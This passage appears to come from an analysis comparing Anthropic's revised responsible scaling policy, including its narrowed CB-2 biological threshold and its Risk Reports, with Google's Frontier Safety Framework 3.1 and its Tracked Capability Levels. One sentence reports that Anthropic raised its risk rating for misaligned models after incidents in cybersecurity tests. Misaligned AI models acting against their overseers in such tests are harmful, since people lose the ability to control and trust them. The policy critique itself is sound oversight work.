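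The earlier policy had been a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, as Anthropic put it in version 2.2. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the current version, Anthropic commits itself to delaying development or deployment in two situations:

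- It has a significant lead with a "highly capable" model and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

"Highly capable" here means a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Even an alarming biological test result does not trigger either commitment on its own. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

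The change makes the warning margin almost irrelevant for the first biological threshold, because Anthropic now promises to maintain the protections as a standing measure and its leading models have them without Anthropic having to argue again how close each one is to the threshold. For later thresholds, the margin is no longer binding, because the current version drops the general rule that a model counts as having crossed a threshold unless Anthropic can show otherwise. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether a threshold has been crossed, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk.

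Graded risk assessments allow finer distinctions than a yes or no. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But the policy does not specify what the company must do when an assessment moves by one step. Outside review could put pressure on the company, but it is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review.

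### A threshold that moved

On 26 May 2026, in version 3.3, Anthropic also limited the next biological threshold, now called CB-2, to models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons. A model would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs to do what otherwise requires one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

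Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the older version had covered significant help to threat actors in general, while the new one treats top specialists as the only bottleneck that matters. He argued that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and so weakens the policy. He also criticised the Opus 4.8 system card, dated two days after the change, for describing the change as a clarification.

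The wording mattered for the next release. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It added in the card for *Claude Fable 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model that does this would have come very close to the older threshold, as Zvi describes it, and may well have crossed it.

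Anthropic reasonably argues that "significantly help" was too vague to test, and that a missing specialist is a more concrete obstacle. But the new definition is also difficult to test. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on a later model, points out that Anthropic's conclusion depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

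Anthropic now often assesses models below its frontier by comparing them with its most capable model. It judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond that model, and Zvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that assessments of Opus models take place in the "shadow" of Mythos. The reasoning is sound, since a weaker model should not cross a threshold that a stronger one has not reached. But it makes several clearances depend on the stronger model's clearance, which was far from certain for Mythos 5.

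Crossing CB-2 would have smaller practical consequences than crossing the old ASL-4 threshold would have had. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at about RAND's fourth level. Anthropic could widen the filters while still unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, much as it did for Opus 4. The stronger security would take years, and Anthropic no longer promises to provide it alone.

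### Google's Tracked Capability Levels

Google added thresholds to its rules in April 2026 instead of loosening its commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model may pose a risk of "significant" but not "severe" harm. In an April update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, by Flynn, King and Dragan, Google said the new levels would help it find less extreme risks sooner.

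Google bases alert thresholds on time and TCLs on the amount of harm. In CBRN, a model reaches the TCL if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. It reaches the Critical Capability Level (CCL) if the expected additional harm is severe.

The consequences differ as well:

| What the model reaches | What Google must do |
|---|---|
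| Alert threshold | Assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan |
| TCL for misuse | Develop and test safeguards, and have an internal body accept the remaining risk before external release |
| CCL for misuse | The same, with a safety case |

Unlike an alert, a TCL requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. If a model passes the TCL before the CCL, as the definitions suggest it should, Google will already have safeguards in place when it becomes unsure whether the model has reached the CCL. The new level can therefore act as a safety margin, even though Google introduced it to address smaller harms.

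That benefit does not extend to cybersecurity. Google created TCLs for CBRN and for the combined field of AI research and misalignment, but none for cyberattacks, where successive Gemini models had set off the same alert for a year. Version 3.1 instead allows Google to move an alert threshold if a model has reached it but is still far from the CCL. This could make the alert informative again, but Google could also move the threshold to suppress an inconvenient alert, and the framework does not require Google to publish the old or new threshold score.

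The gap between Google's alert thresholds and the CCLs may have shrunk. In spring 2025, Google described the thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs. In the glossary of version 3.1, it says it sets them "marginally earlier". Google gives no figures with either description, so only the wording may have changed. If the gap did shrink, an alert now leaves less time to prepare.

Google also left one of its better practices out of its rules. In November 2025 the company said it would apply mitigations to models it could not show to be below a CCL, yet version 3.1 contains no general rule for such models. It sets out what makes the risk acceptable when an assessment indicates that a model has reached a CCL and when it indicates that the model has not, but in most of the 2025 cases the assessment indicated neither.
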